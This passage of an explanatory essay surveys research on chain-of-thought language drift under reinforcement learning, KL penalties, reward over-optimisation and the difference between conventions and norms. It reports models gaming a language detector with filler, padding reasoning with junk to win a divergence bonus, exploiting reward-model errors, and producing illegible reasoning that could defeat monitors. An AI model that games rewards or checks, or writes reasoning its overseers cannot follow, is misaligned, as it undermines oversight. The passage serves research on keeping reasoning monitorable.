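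A model that makes more mistakes might also write reasoning that is harder to follow, so differences in accuracy could distort the comparison. The supervised Llama and Gemma models were more accurate than their RLVR counterparts. For each of those supervised runs, the researchers therefore also tested an earlier or later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) whose accuracy was closest to that of the RLVR model with the same seed. For Qwen, the RLVR model was more accurate, so they chose an RLVR checkpoint to match the supervised model.

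The legibility figures in the table measure the gap between RLVR and supervised traces, added up across the cuts as an area under a curve. A negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to follow. The figures are not percentages, so their signs and relative sizes matter most.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
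| Outside readers, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Outside readers, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Readers from other seeds, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Readers from other seeds, matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Llama and Gemma became less legible to outside readers under RLVR than under supervised training, even at matched accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference.

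The sample traces suggest mild drift, mostly clumsy wording and mislabelled quantities. In one problem, Amy makes 20 more friends than Lily, who makes 50, and the question asks for their total. An RLVR-trained Gemma correctly gives Amy 70 friends, then writes that Lily's total is 50 + 50 = 100, and adds 20 to get the right answer, 120. The arithmetic is correct, but "Lily's total" no longer refers to Lily's friends. A supervised model added 50 and 70. Sullivan and Koller say none of this approaches the illegibility of some frontier models.

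To check that the models used their reasoning traces, the researchers replaced the traces with ones of similar length from other questions. This made the original answer less probable in every run, but by only about five percentage points in one of Gemma's accuracy-matched supervised runs. The model from that run seems to have relied little on its own trace, which makes the matched comparison for Gemma less informative.

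In this test, a difference in layout can also look like a difference in language. Some RLVR traces begin by restating every quantity in the question, so cutting them at 60% may remove a calculation that a shorter solution has already finished by that point. Supervised training also taught the models to write like the example solutions, which present human reasoning in a compact, familiar form. RLVR traces could be harder to predict from than text in that form without being hard for a person to read in full.

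### Whether each run drifts its own way

To compare the directions of drift, Sullivan and Koller replaced the outside readers with models from the other four seeds. For example, the other RLVR-trained Llamas read each RLVR-trained Llama's traces. They understood one another's traces less well than the supervised Llamas did, and the same was true of Gemma. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, which would match the self-play pattern.

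Sullivan and Koller compared RLVR groups with supervised groups and excluded each writer from its own set of readers. Their result could mean that RLVR models write in private codes, or that they write less clearly for everyone. This makes the comparison weaker than cross-play in games. The equivalent test for language models would check whether a model can predict the answer better from its own partial traces than from those of another seed.

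There are two more reasons for caution. All the supervised models learned from the same example solutions, which should make them unusually good at reading one another. And in all four comparisons for Llama and Gemma, RLVR had a smaller disadvantage with readers from other seeds than with outside readers. The readers and prompts differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but we would expect this result if separate runs also shared some of their new habits. The experiment gives suggestive evidence of arbitrary drift, but the effect is far smaller than in Hanabi, where agents fail almost completely with unfamiliar partners.

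### Why tasks new to the model might matter

Qwen's RLVR runs were much more mutually intelligible than its supervised runs. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to abilities Qwen already had. After answering a question, the base models went on to generate more questions, and the scoring counted only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was right in 41% of cases where it gave several, and its only or last answer was right in another 20%. Learning to stop after the first answer could therefore account for about two-thirds of its eventual gain. Sullivan and Koller call this sharpening, meaning that training makes an existing ability more reliable.

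Llama and Gemma had less existing behaviour for RLVR to draw out. By the same combined count, Llama rose from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that RLVR had to find new behaviour. When an unfamiliar line of reasoning happens to produce the right answer, the reward reinforces all of it, including its wording. If a familiar line already works, reinforcement learning tends to converge on it because that requires a smaller change to the model.

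The theory fits Jose's finding that harder questions elicited less legible text. It also fits the behavior of the translation agents, which learned from talks and drifted when they had to handle captions. If the theory is right, models will drift most on problems where developers lack good human solutions, which are also the problems where they most need RLVR.

So far, the evidence for this explanation is the contrast between one model family and two others. Qwen was also larger and began with far greater ability in mathematics. Training the same model on both familiar and unfamiliar problems would test the explanation much more directly, but nobody in this experiment did so. It would also help if the unfamiliar problems were easy enough for the model to receive frequent rewards. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because correct answers were so rare that training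 had little to reinforce. If so, drift should be greatest at some middle level of difficulty.

### What the theorems establish

Sullivan and Koller also prove three theorems, for which they define language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{human}}(z,y\,|\,x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\,|\,x)\big)\Big].$$

Here *x* is a question, *z* is a chain of thought, *y* is an answer, and P_human is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would produce. P_human comes first in this KL divergence, unlike in the RLHF penalty, so the divergence measures how much the model has stopped writing what people would write, not what strange things it writes instead.

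The first theorem concerns sequences of models in which the expected reward never falls. It proves that drift in such a sequence has no upper limit. The proof mixes the starting model π₀ with a policy π\* that always writes the least human-like reasoning and then gives the best answer:

$$\pi_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0+\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)\pi^*.$$

As *n* grows, the reward doesn't fall, and the probability of all other reasoning approaches zero. Drift therefore grows without limit, but slowly, because it can exceed the starting model's drift by at most ln(*n* + 1). Even when the mixture uses the least human-like reasoning 99.9% of the time, drift is at most 6.9 nats above the starting model's.

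This proves that the reward permits drift, which is the third premise of the original argument in mathematical form. It does not show that any real training method would follow such a path. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, saying that RLVR allows drift but does not cause it on its own.

Their second theorem sets a finite limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning. The training loss covers the reasoning as well as the answer, and it grows without bound as the probability the model assigns to text in its examples approaches zero. The limit can still be very large, and it depends on the examples, so a model trained on garbled solutions can become garbled without violating the theorem.

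The third theorem shows that for any limit on drift, some higher limit would allow a greater expected reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers cannot keep reasoning monitorable at the frontier without sacrificing performance.

A model with the highest possible reward always gives the most likely correct answer, so it assigns zero probability to the other answers people sometimes give. This alone makes its drift infinite, so the proof does not require strange reasoning.

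Suppose people answer a question correctly nine times out of ten. A model copies their correct and mistaken solutions word for word, but makes mistakes less often than they do. If it makes one mistake in 100 attempts, its drift is 0.14 nats. At one in a million, its drift is 1.06 nats, and the drift approaches infinity as the mistakes disappear. Yet everything the model writes is still something a person would have written. A model that produces gibberish half the time and copies people exactly the other half has a drift of at most 0.69 nats, which is less than that of the readable model that makes one mistake in a million attempts.

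Sullivan and Koller concede that the divergence in the proof can come entirely from the answers, with no change to the chain of thought. They reply that human reasoning followed by a different answer is also language drift. They argue that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that kept to human reasoning would have to follow a mistaken argument with a correct answer, so the words of the argument would no longer mean what they did.

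Another possibility is that the model writes the correct arguments that a few people would write, but much more often. If one person in 100 can solve a problem, a model that always reasons like that person has moved a long way from the average human response, but a reader who knows the subject could still follow it. The reply is more persuasive for problems that no human has solved, but even there a new proof can use words in their ordinary meanings.

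The theorem also does not establish how much reward would be lost under a given limit on drift, so it gives no estimate of what developers would lose by requiring readable reasoning. In the example, a drift of 0.37 nats already allows 99.9% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the loss probably depends on the task, and they had not tested the theorem experimentally.

### Shorthand, leftovers, drift or private notes

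The experiments are consistent with several explanations of odd reasoning, and different passages may have different causes. The explanation that has attracted the most concern is that models are developing a more efficient language. Many developers penalise long chains of thought, which encourages abbreviation. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with such a penalty, and it drops verbs and spaces as its reasoning continues.

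But its abbreviations are not always shorter in tokens. When solving a puzzle about animals, it replaced "Dog" with "Dg" and "Fish" with "Fs", though each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. A later passage used 92 tokens in shorthand but would have used 89 in full words. This looks more like an imitation of human notes than an efficient new code. DeepSeek's reasoning has also included a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a common mistake when people type Chinese phonetically.

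Other strange text may be a harmless by-product of training. If a model repeats a word in an otherwise successful response, the reward reinforces the repetition along with the useful reasoning. That could explain o3's long runs of "disclaim" and "overshadow", which are hard to read as any kind of thought. But QwQ made more mistakes when Jose cut its reasoning short, which is evidence against this explanation. Some odd tokens may help without carrying any meaning, perhaps by breaking a repetitive pattern or leading the model into its next useful step. If so, a monitor could not translate them.

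The explanation closest to self-play is natural drift, in which words change meaning because the reward doesn't keep their meanings fixed, even if the new usage is no better than English. Sceptics reply that pretraining gives models a strong habit of ordinary language, and that developers can restore it by training on clear examples between rounds of reinforcement learning. Researchers who examined o3 before its safety training report a mixture of causes. The extreme repetition appeared mainly after that training, but some words had already acquired new meanings. If so, the repetition and the new meanings need separate explanations, and only the new meanings are good evidence of drift from outcome-based training.

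Some of the text may also be hard to follow because the reader lacks context. People write notes to themselves that a stranger can't follow, without having invented a language. AISI expected that context would explain some of Astra's phrases, which supports this explanation. So does "watchers", whose meaning becomes clear after a few examples. The same possibility is a problem for Sullivan and Koller's test, which deliberately withholds the question from the reader. But this explanation offers only limited reassurance, because notes in a familiar human style can still defeat a monitor that has to judge them quickly.

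These accounts predict different results for experiments that researchers could run on the same set of models:

| Explanation | Delete only the odd words | Compare separate seeds | Give the reader more context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | Accuracy falls | Similar forms where one is clearly more efficient | Helps once the reader learns the code |
| Harmless leftovers | Accuracy stays the same | Different words | Doesn't help |
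| Natural drift | Accuracy falls | Different words or meanings | Helps with that run only |
| Notes not written for the reader | Accuracy falls | Similar style | Helps a great deal |

Deleting the odd words could mislead, because it also changes the length and rhythm of the reasoning. A better test would replace them with a plain-English paraphrase in some traces and with unrelated words of the same length in others. If the paraphrase preserved accuracy and the unrelated words did not, the original words had a meaning that English could express. If both preserved accuracy, the model's accuracy depended on the length of the text rather than on the specific words.

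The most useful experiment for the comparison with self-play would be to train several copies of a larger model with RLVR on hard problems, each from a different seed. Each copy would then read partial traces from itself, from the other copies and from the model before RLVR. If a copy did better with its own traces than with equally accurate traces from the other copies, that would be evidence of a private convention. If each copy could read the others' traces just as well as its own, but outsiders could not follow any of them, the drift would be real but shared, and a single translator might work for all the copies.

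## What a penalty against the reference model can hold in place

The standard remedy for drift in language models, a KL penalty toward the original model, predates the reasoning models that now raise concern about it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They hired labellers to compare sample texts and used RLHF to train GPT-2 to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise articles.

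The researchers wanted the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were reliable. In the style tasks, the labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model, so in some experiments the researchers adjusted β to reach a target distance. For continuations of 24 tokens, the target was 6 nats in the descriptive task and 10 in the cheerful one.

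The penalty kept the model writing English even when a bug reversed the reward during training. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. Ziegler and colleagues remark that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The news summaries failed less dramatically. With β fixed at 0.1, the model copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of articles, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. The copied sentences were in good English, but the model had mostly stopped paraphrasing.

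### Over-optimisation with and without a penalty

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model moves further from its starting point. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked its responses with the gold model.

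The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score suggested continued improvement. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where π_init is the starting model and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same divergence.

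Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its coefficient, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved, though the proxy score at a given distance was higher. A penalised run followed the same gold-score curve and settled earlier, much like a run stopped early. They caution that this result could be sensitive to other training settings.

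If that holds in general, the penalty limits how far a model moves from the reference model but doesn't steer it toward a better policy. Anchored training did lead to a better policy in Diplomacy, largely because the simulated players around the agent behaved somewhat like people. RLHF has no such players, so the penalty can't help in the same way.

A well-chosen penalty can still produce a better model than no penalty. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports poor human ratings at penalty coefficients of 0 and 2, and the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02. This is compatible with the penalty acting like early stopping, because a training run of fixed length can go past the point of best ratings without a penalty and fall short of it with a heavy one.

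The same rise and fall appears in methods such as DPO, which train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that Gao and colleagues' curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic one. Correcting for response length did not stop the over-optimisation.

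How much divergence a developer can afford depends on the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimised by picking the best of many samples or by reweighting the samples according to reward. Their theory and measurements agree that the gain grows roughly as

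$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. Beyond about ln M, apart from a constant that depends on how well comparisons carry over between prompts, extra divergence buys nothing and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much human data thus supports only about 2.3 more nats.

### What fits inside a small average

A KL budget sounds like a limit on how much a model can change, but it limits an average, and a large change in one behaviour can fit under a small average. Suppose the reference model does something with probability *p*, and training raises that to *q* while leaving everything else in its old proportions. The divergence is

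$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

If the reference model does something with probability *p* of 1 in 10,000, then under a budget of 5 nats the trained model can do it with probability *q* as high as 61.5%.

| KL budget (nats) | Highest probability from 1 in 10,000 | Highest probability from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 16% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 28% | 18% |
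| 5 | 61.5% | 41% |
| 9.21 | 100% | 71% |

The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful text would have been enough to make a 1-in-10,000 behaviour universal.

These are upper limits, and many optimisation methods stay far below them. Picking the best of *n* samples has a divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking the best of about 400 uses 5 nats. Even if the reward model always scored the rare behaviour highest, that behaviour would be selected only about 4% of the time, because the 400 samples would usually not contain it. Reinforcement learning can instead use the whole KL budget to make one behaviour more likely. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

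Averaging the KL divergence over prompts can also hide large changes on a few of them. A model could behave exactly like the reference on 99% of prompts and diverge from it by 9.21 nats on each of the rest. The average would be only about 0.09 nats, but on one prompt in a hundred the model would always do something the reference does once in 10,000 times. Lambert says that practitioners watch the KL curve during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, so a value of 0.09 would not alarm them.

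In practice, penalties reduce the reward in proportion to the divergence from the reference model, without capping that divergence. At a coefficient of 0.02, diverging by 5 nats subtracts 0.1 from the reward, so training still favors the change if it adds more than 0.1 before the penalty.

A penalty on the whole text resists pervasive strange wording far more strongly than it resists one bad decision in ordinary prose. Suppose a model replaces 50 words in a long chain of thought with words that the reference would have used there once in a thousand times. Each replacement adds about 6.9 nats to the divergence from the reference, and all 50 add 345. At a coefficient of 0.02, the reward would have to rise by 6.9 to offset the penalty, compared with 0.1 for the single change of conduct.

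After an odd word has appeared once, a language model usually gives it a higher probability, so the penalty for later uses may be much smaller. The penalty also measures how likely the reference model is to write the words, not whether they keep their usual meaning. For example, Lee and colleagues' translator lost much of the French content even though a language-model score kept its English fairly fluent.

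### Rewards with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines an even worse case for the penalty, in which the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If they follow a normal distribution, huge errors are extremely rare, and K nats of divergence from the reference model can raise the average reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, huge errors are still uncommon but much less rare, and that limit disappears.

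Suppose that for any large number *t*, one in *t*² of the reference model's responses scores above *t* by mistake. One response in 100 million then scores above 10,000. These responses average about 20,000, so a policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 200, with a KL divergence of 0.13 nats from the reference model. Responses that score above a million are one in a trillion and average about two million, so producing them 0.1% of the time raises the average reward by about 2,000, with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. If scores followed a normal curve, a divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the average reward by at most a fifth of a standard deviation.

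In this example, the reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero. The model is no more useful than before, because 99.9% of its responses haven't changed and the rest only exploit the errors. No positive penalty coefficient prevents this. The normalising sum in the RLHF closed form becomes infinite, so the formula no longer gives a best policy.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of a response's real value, weakening the penalty can keep raising that value along with the reward. They also tested some existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. The heavy-tail problem doesn't arise in the simplest form of RLVR, because a reward that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise cannot have a heavy tail. The 5-nat problem still arises, since it requires only a modest gain in reward.

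### Reasoning models without the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have stopped using the penalty. Lambert reports that the team behind GLM-5, a large open model from China, removed it so that the model would improve faster during reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

Lambert also worked on a project that measured the trade-off. *Tmax* (2026) describes an open recipe for training agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Its 9-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to Lambert, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set the penalty's coefficient to zero in the final recipe.

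In training on questions about space and movement in video, however, *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and that a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented it. The paper suggests that the cause may be particular to this kind of problem.

Lambert attributes the trend to verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. A program that checks the final number is harder to fool than a network trained to predict what people like. This removes one of the reasons Ziegler and colleagues had for the penalty, which was to keep the model where the reward is valid. Their other main reason was to keep the text coherent when the reward did not measure coherence. That reason is as strong now as it was in 2019, because a program that checks only the answer doesn't measure the coherence of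 the reasoning either.

### Staying close to the last update

Developers still restrain the model, and many now do so relative to the copy that generated the training text. Lambert calls movement away from that copy drift from the sampler.

In a large training run, one program generates text and another updates the weights. An agent's task may take more than 20 turns, and by the time it ends, the model in training may be several updates ahead of the copy that wrote the text. The two programs can also compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. The training formula corrects for the mismatch with a ratio of the two probabilities, but for rare tokens this ratio can become very large and ruin the update. In the TMax runs, training was stable below five turns and became less stable beyond ten.

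The new methods handle this by ignoring tokens on which the two versions disagree too much. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 each use a form of this. It makes every update more trustworthy but doesn't determine where a long series of updates leads.

Updates small enough to pass a check against the sampler can still add up to a large divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues observed that without a penalty, this divergence grows approximately with the square of the number of updates. If each update moved a model 0.0001 nats from its predecessor, always in the same direction, this rule would put it roughly 100 nats from the start after 1,000 updates.

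The sampler also drifts with the model. If the model has begun to use "illusions" in a private sense, the copy that generated the text a few minutes ago used it that way too, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the change. A run can therefore be stable in this sense from beginning to end while the model's usage moves away from ordinary language.

### How near the model stays without being held

*RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) gives some support for training without a penalty. As Lambert summarises it, many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find ones close in KL to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples moves further for the same performance and damages more of the model's other abilities. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted this forgetting with an R² of 0.96.

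The cause appears to be that the model trains on text it has just written. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen text the model already produces at least occasionally, whereas training on examples from elsewhere can pull the model toward text it would never have written. Experiments tested learning from the model's own samples separately from penalising wrong answers. The former accounted for the whole difference, and the latter contributed nothing noticeable.

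This is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's finding that RLVR made Llama and Gemma less legible than supervised training did, because the two studies measure different distances. People wrote Sullivan and Koller's example solutions in a compact, familiar form, so a model could move far from its starting point by becoming easier to read. Staying near the starting model is the same as staying near human writing only if the starting model already solves the problem in a readable way.

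RL's Razor also compares methods at equal performance, and sets no limit on the total distance from the original model. For a difficult task, even the nearest solution may be far away, and the result doesn't guarantee that it will be legible. The result is most reassuring for cases like Sullivan and Koller's Qwen model, where training mostly drew out an ability that was already there.

### Paying a model to diverge

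If distance from the reference produced illegible reasoning, rewarding distance should produce a lot of it. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project in the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, tried this when training two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Most of the questions were school-level word problems. The KL coefficient ranged from −0.1 to 0.1, and negative values reward the model for moving away from the reference.

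With a negative coefficient, the models often still got the right answers by reasoning that anyone could follow, then added junk to collect the bonus for diverging from the reference model. In one example, a clear calculation of someone's weekly activities ended in hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. KL divergence adds up token by token, so a long meaningless tail is an easy way to increase it without endangering the answer. When asked what the strange tokens meant, the models could not explain them.

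Models with a coefficient of −0.05 often stayed fully legible to the end when the team generated the training text at a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model choose its most likely words more consistently.

High temperature had the stronger effect. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for varied output, models began to mix foreign words and fragments of code into their reasoning, while accuracy held steady or rose. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the bonus nearly eliminated this mixing on the school-level questions. But on a larger, harder problem set, a model trained at 1.5 without the bonus still developed it, and some of it remained when the model was sampled at a normal temperature.

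Nearly all of this text looked like filler between intelligible steps. The team judged this by reading and did not test whether deleting the filler would lower accuracy, so they can't rule out that some tokens helped. In Jose's experiment with QwQ, cutting the reasoning short at the first illegible passage increased errors, so the question should stay open for larger models.

Several of the odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", turned up in independent runs with different random seeds. Randomly chosen codes would rarely coincide like this. The runs started from the same model, so high temperature may have exposed the same weak points in it. This drift doesn't look like that of the Hanabi agents, which developed separate conventions.

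The experiments also don't show how much a positive coefficient protects readability in practice, because the comparison across coefficients covers only accuracy and whether a model could avoid the word "determine" on request. Developers don't reward models for diverging, and small models on easy problems have little need for a new way of reasoning. The junk does show that KL is a poor gauge of legibility, since a model can be far from its reference and still easy to follow. As in the 5-nat example, a model can also be close to its reference and behave very differently from it.

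### Rewarding the language directly

DeepSeek took a more direct approach. R1-Zero was trained with checkable rewards, without first being fine-tuned on example solutions, and it often mixed languages in its reasoning. For its successor, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on readable examples, then added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this reward slightly lowered performance, and that the company accepted the loss because people found the result easier to read.

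Sullivan and Koller's third theorem implies that some limit on drift will always reduce reward, but not by how much. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report measurements for a related case in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*. They trained Qwen models to answer mathematics questions in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, and to reason in the language of the question. The table gives averages over the five languages for the 8-billion-parameter model on one benchmark.

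| What the reward covered | Correct answers | Reasoning steps in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 40.0% | 7% |
| The answer, plus a bonus for using the right language | 31.8% | 98% |
| The answer, plus a language requirement that rose gradually | 38.3% | 98% |

The simple bonus lowered accuracy by about eight points, while the gradual method lowered it by less than two. The gradual method began with reasoning in which 30% of the English steps had been replaced by translations, then raised the required share of the new language whenever the model was meeting the current target. The methods also started from different example data, so the schedule may not explain the whole gap. The accuracy lost by keeping reasoning in a readable language therefore depends heavily on the training method. The loss should also be smaller for a model that only has to stay in English,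 where its reasoning is already strongest.

When the reward covered only the answer, the models fell back on English whatever the language of the question. Optimisation led them away from the language the user would expect, but always toward the same familiar one.

A language reward can fail like any other proxy. In one of the methods that Wang and colleagues reproduced for comparison, an automatic detector judged the language of each response as a whole, while another model rewarded reasoning that matched the English version. The trained model inserted enough of the target language to pass the detector and filled the rest with low-quality text that often contained Chinese and English words. DeepSeek's measure has a similar gap. It counts words, so it can't detect an English word used in a private sense. R1's "benz Sibelius", which it wrote in place of the name of a molecule, contains no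 foreign script and would lower the reward little or not at all.

### Moving the model back, or moving the reference

A penalty needs a fixed reference to pull the model toward, but some methods move the model or the reference partway through training. Noukhovitch and colleagues' method, Elastic Reset, moves the model back. During training it keeps a running average of the model's weights, in which recent weights count most. At intervals it replaces the model with that average, then resets the average to the original model. This removes much of the drift while keeping much of what the model has learned.

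They tested it on Lee and colleagues' game of translating French into German by way of English.

| Training during the game | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| English writer frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Task reward only | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Task reward with a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Human translations mixed in | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty barely slowed the loss of English. As in Lu and colleagues' test, though, its reference model was not given the French, so it was weaker than the reference in RLHF. Elastic Reset kept the original English score and nearly all the gain in German. The timing helped a little, because the run ended about 4,000 updates after the second reset, before much new drift could build up.

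The method also worked on a chatbot for technical questions, built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty reduced the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%. Adding Elastic Reset to the same penalty kept the share at 11.0% and gave a slightly higher reward. So returning to the original weights can preserve abilities that a model loses with the penalty alone. However, programming success measures retained ability, and Noukhovitch and colleagues did not test whether people found the chatbot's answers easier to understand.

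Wang and colleagues moved the reference instead. Their original reference model reasoned mostly in English, so a penalty toward it held back the change they wanted. Whenever the KL loss passed 0.2, they made the current model the new reference and continued with a coefficient of 0.001. The switch to French or Thai then went ahead, because each reset removed the penalty for changes already made. Resets would also remove the penalty for a gradual switch to a private shorthand. A penalty can't distinguish welcome departures from unwelcome ones, so the language reward made that distinction in this study.

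*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses a scheme in which each round's result becomes the next reference. In theory, even this moving reference leaves the proportions among equally rewarded responses unchanged.

Real training is less exact because each round learns from a limited number of samples. A strange phrase that happens to appear in a few successful answers becomes slightly more common. A penalty against a fixed reference model keeps pushing the phrase back toward its original frequency. If the reference is reset to the current model, the penalty no longer corrects that increase, and chance changes from the next round add to it.

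When a developer builds a new model on top of an old one, a penalty against the old model can also preserve its habits. The SPAR team's reference models had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so even positive penalty coefficients pulled toward R1's habits and only indirectly toward human ones. Suppose a reference model uses a private term 90% of the time and the plain word 10%, and both earn the same reward. The optimal policy under the penalty still uses the private term 90% of the time, and the penalty makes plain English harder to restore.

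The penalty is easy to overcome, though. Reversing those proportions takes a reward of β ln 81 for the plain word, or about 0.09 when β is 0.02. A developer who can recognise the private term could restore the plain word with a small bonus. But recognising the term is difficult, and requires a reader whose own language has not drifted in the same way.

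## Where conventions and human norms come apart

A developer who rewards a model for using a plain word instead of a private one is correcting a convention, since the private word would have worked just as well if everyone had learned it. Training a model not to deceive people upholds a norm, because deceit would not work as well as honesty even if everyone practiced it. Games such as Hanabi provide evidence about conventions, but much of the worry about language models is about norms.

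### Driving on the left

The usual starting point is a definition that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969. (He is not the Lewis of the haggling experiments.) He began with coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and could do so in more than one way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, a regular pattern of behaviour is a convention in a group if its members all know, and know that the others know, and so on, that:

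1. everyone follows the pattern;
2. everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all follow it, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer that all follow some other, incompatible pattern, provided that at least all but one followed that.

The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary. Driving on the left meets it, since drivers would happily keep right if everyone else did. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, largely to match its neighbours.

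A Hanabi network can follow a convention without knowing what its partner knows. Tyler Burge argued that even people can follow a convention without realising that it is arbitrary. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge considers their language conventional because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned another with similar effort. In a training run, the random seed can have the same role as historical accident.

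*Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single agent can have conventions in Lewis's sense. It credits Otto Neurath with a related point about language, that a person relates to their future self much as two people relate to each other. This fits a model that reads its own chain of thought. The model has to give a word the same meaning when it reads line 200 as when it wrote line 10, but many different words could serve for that meaning.

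Arbitrariness also comes in degrees. Cailin O'Connor has proposed an information-theoretic measure of it, based on how likely each outcome was to emerge. A similar measure is easy to calculate from repeated training runs. If half the runs keep left and half keep right, the outcome has one bit of arbitrariness. In the signalling game, which has 120 equally likely codes, the outcome has 6.9 bits. An outcome that every run reaches has none.

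### Not deceiving people

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, distinguishes conventions from social norms by the problem each solves. Once others follow a convention, following it is in one's own interest, since a driver who keeps right in Britain endangers himself as well as others. People need social norms when their interests conflict but they could still gain by cooperating. Following a norm is often against one's own interest, because a seller, for example, might earn more by lying.

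The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) illustrates her account with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A norm of cooperation changes how players rank the outcomes. This is the ranking for one of them:

| What the players do | Without the norm | With the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Second | Best |
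| This player defects, the other cooperates | Best | Third |
| This player cooperates, the other defects | Worst | Worst |
| Both defect | Third | Second |

With the norm in place, neither player wants to defect alone, so cooperation can sustain itself. The change depends on people expecting that enough others will follow the norm, and that those others expect them to follow it too. If a reward function counts only points, the ranking stays as it is in the middle column, however many people hold the norm. Piche and colleagues trained their greedy agents on rewards of this kind.

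Lewis's later work described truthfulness itself as a convention, which at first seems to blur the line between conventions and norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in his terms, people are truthful in a language if they say a sentence only when they believe what it means in that language, and trusting if they believe what they hear. A 2014 assignment for UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy 190* quotes him as agreeing that truthfulness among decent people is a social contract and adding that it is also a convention.

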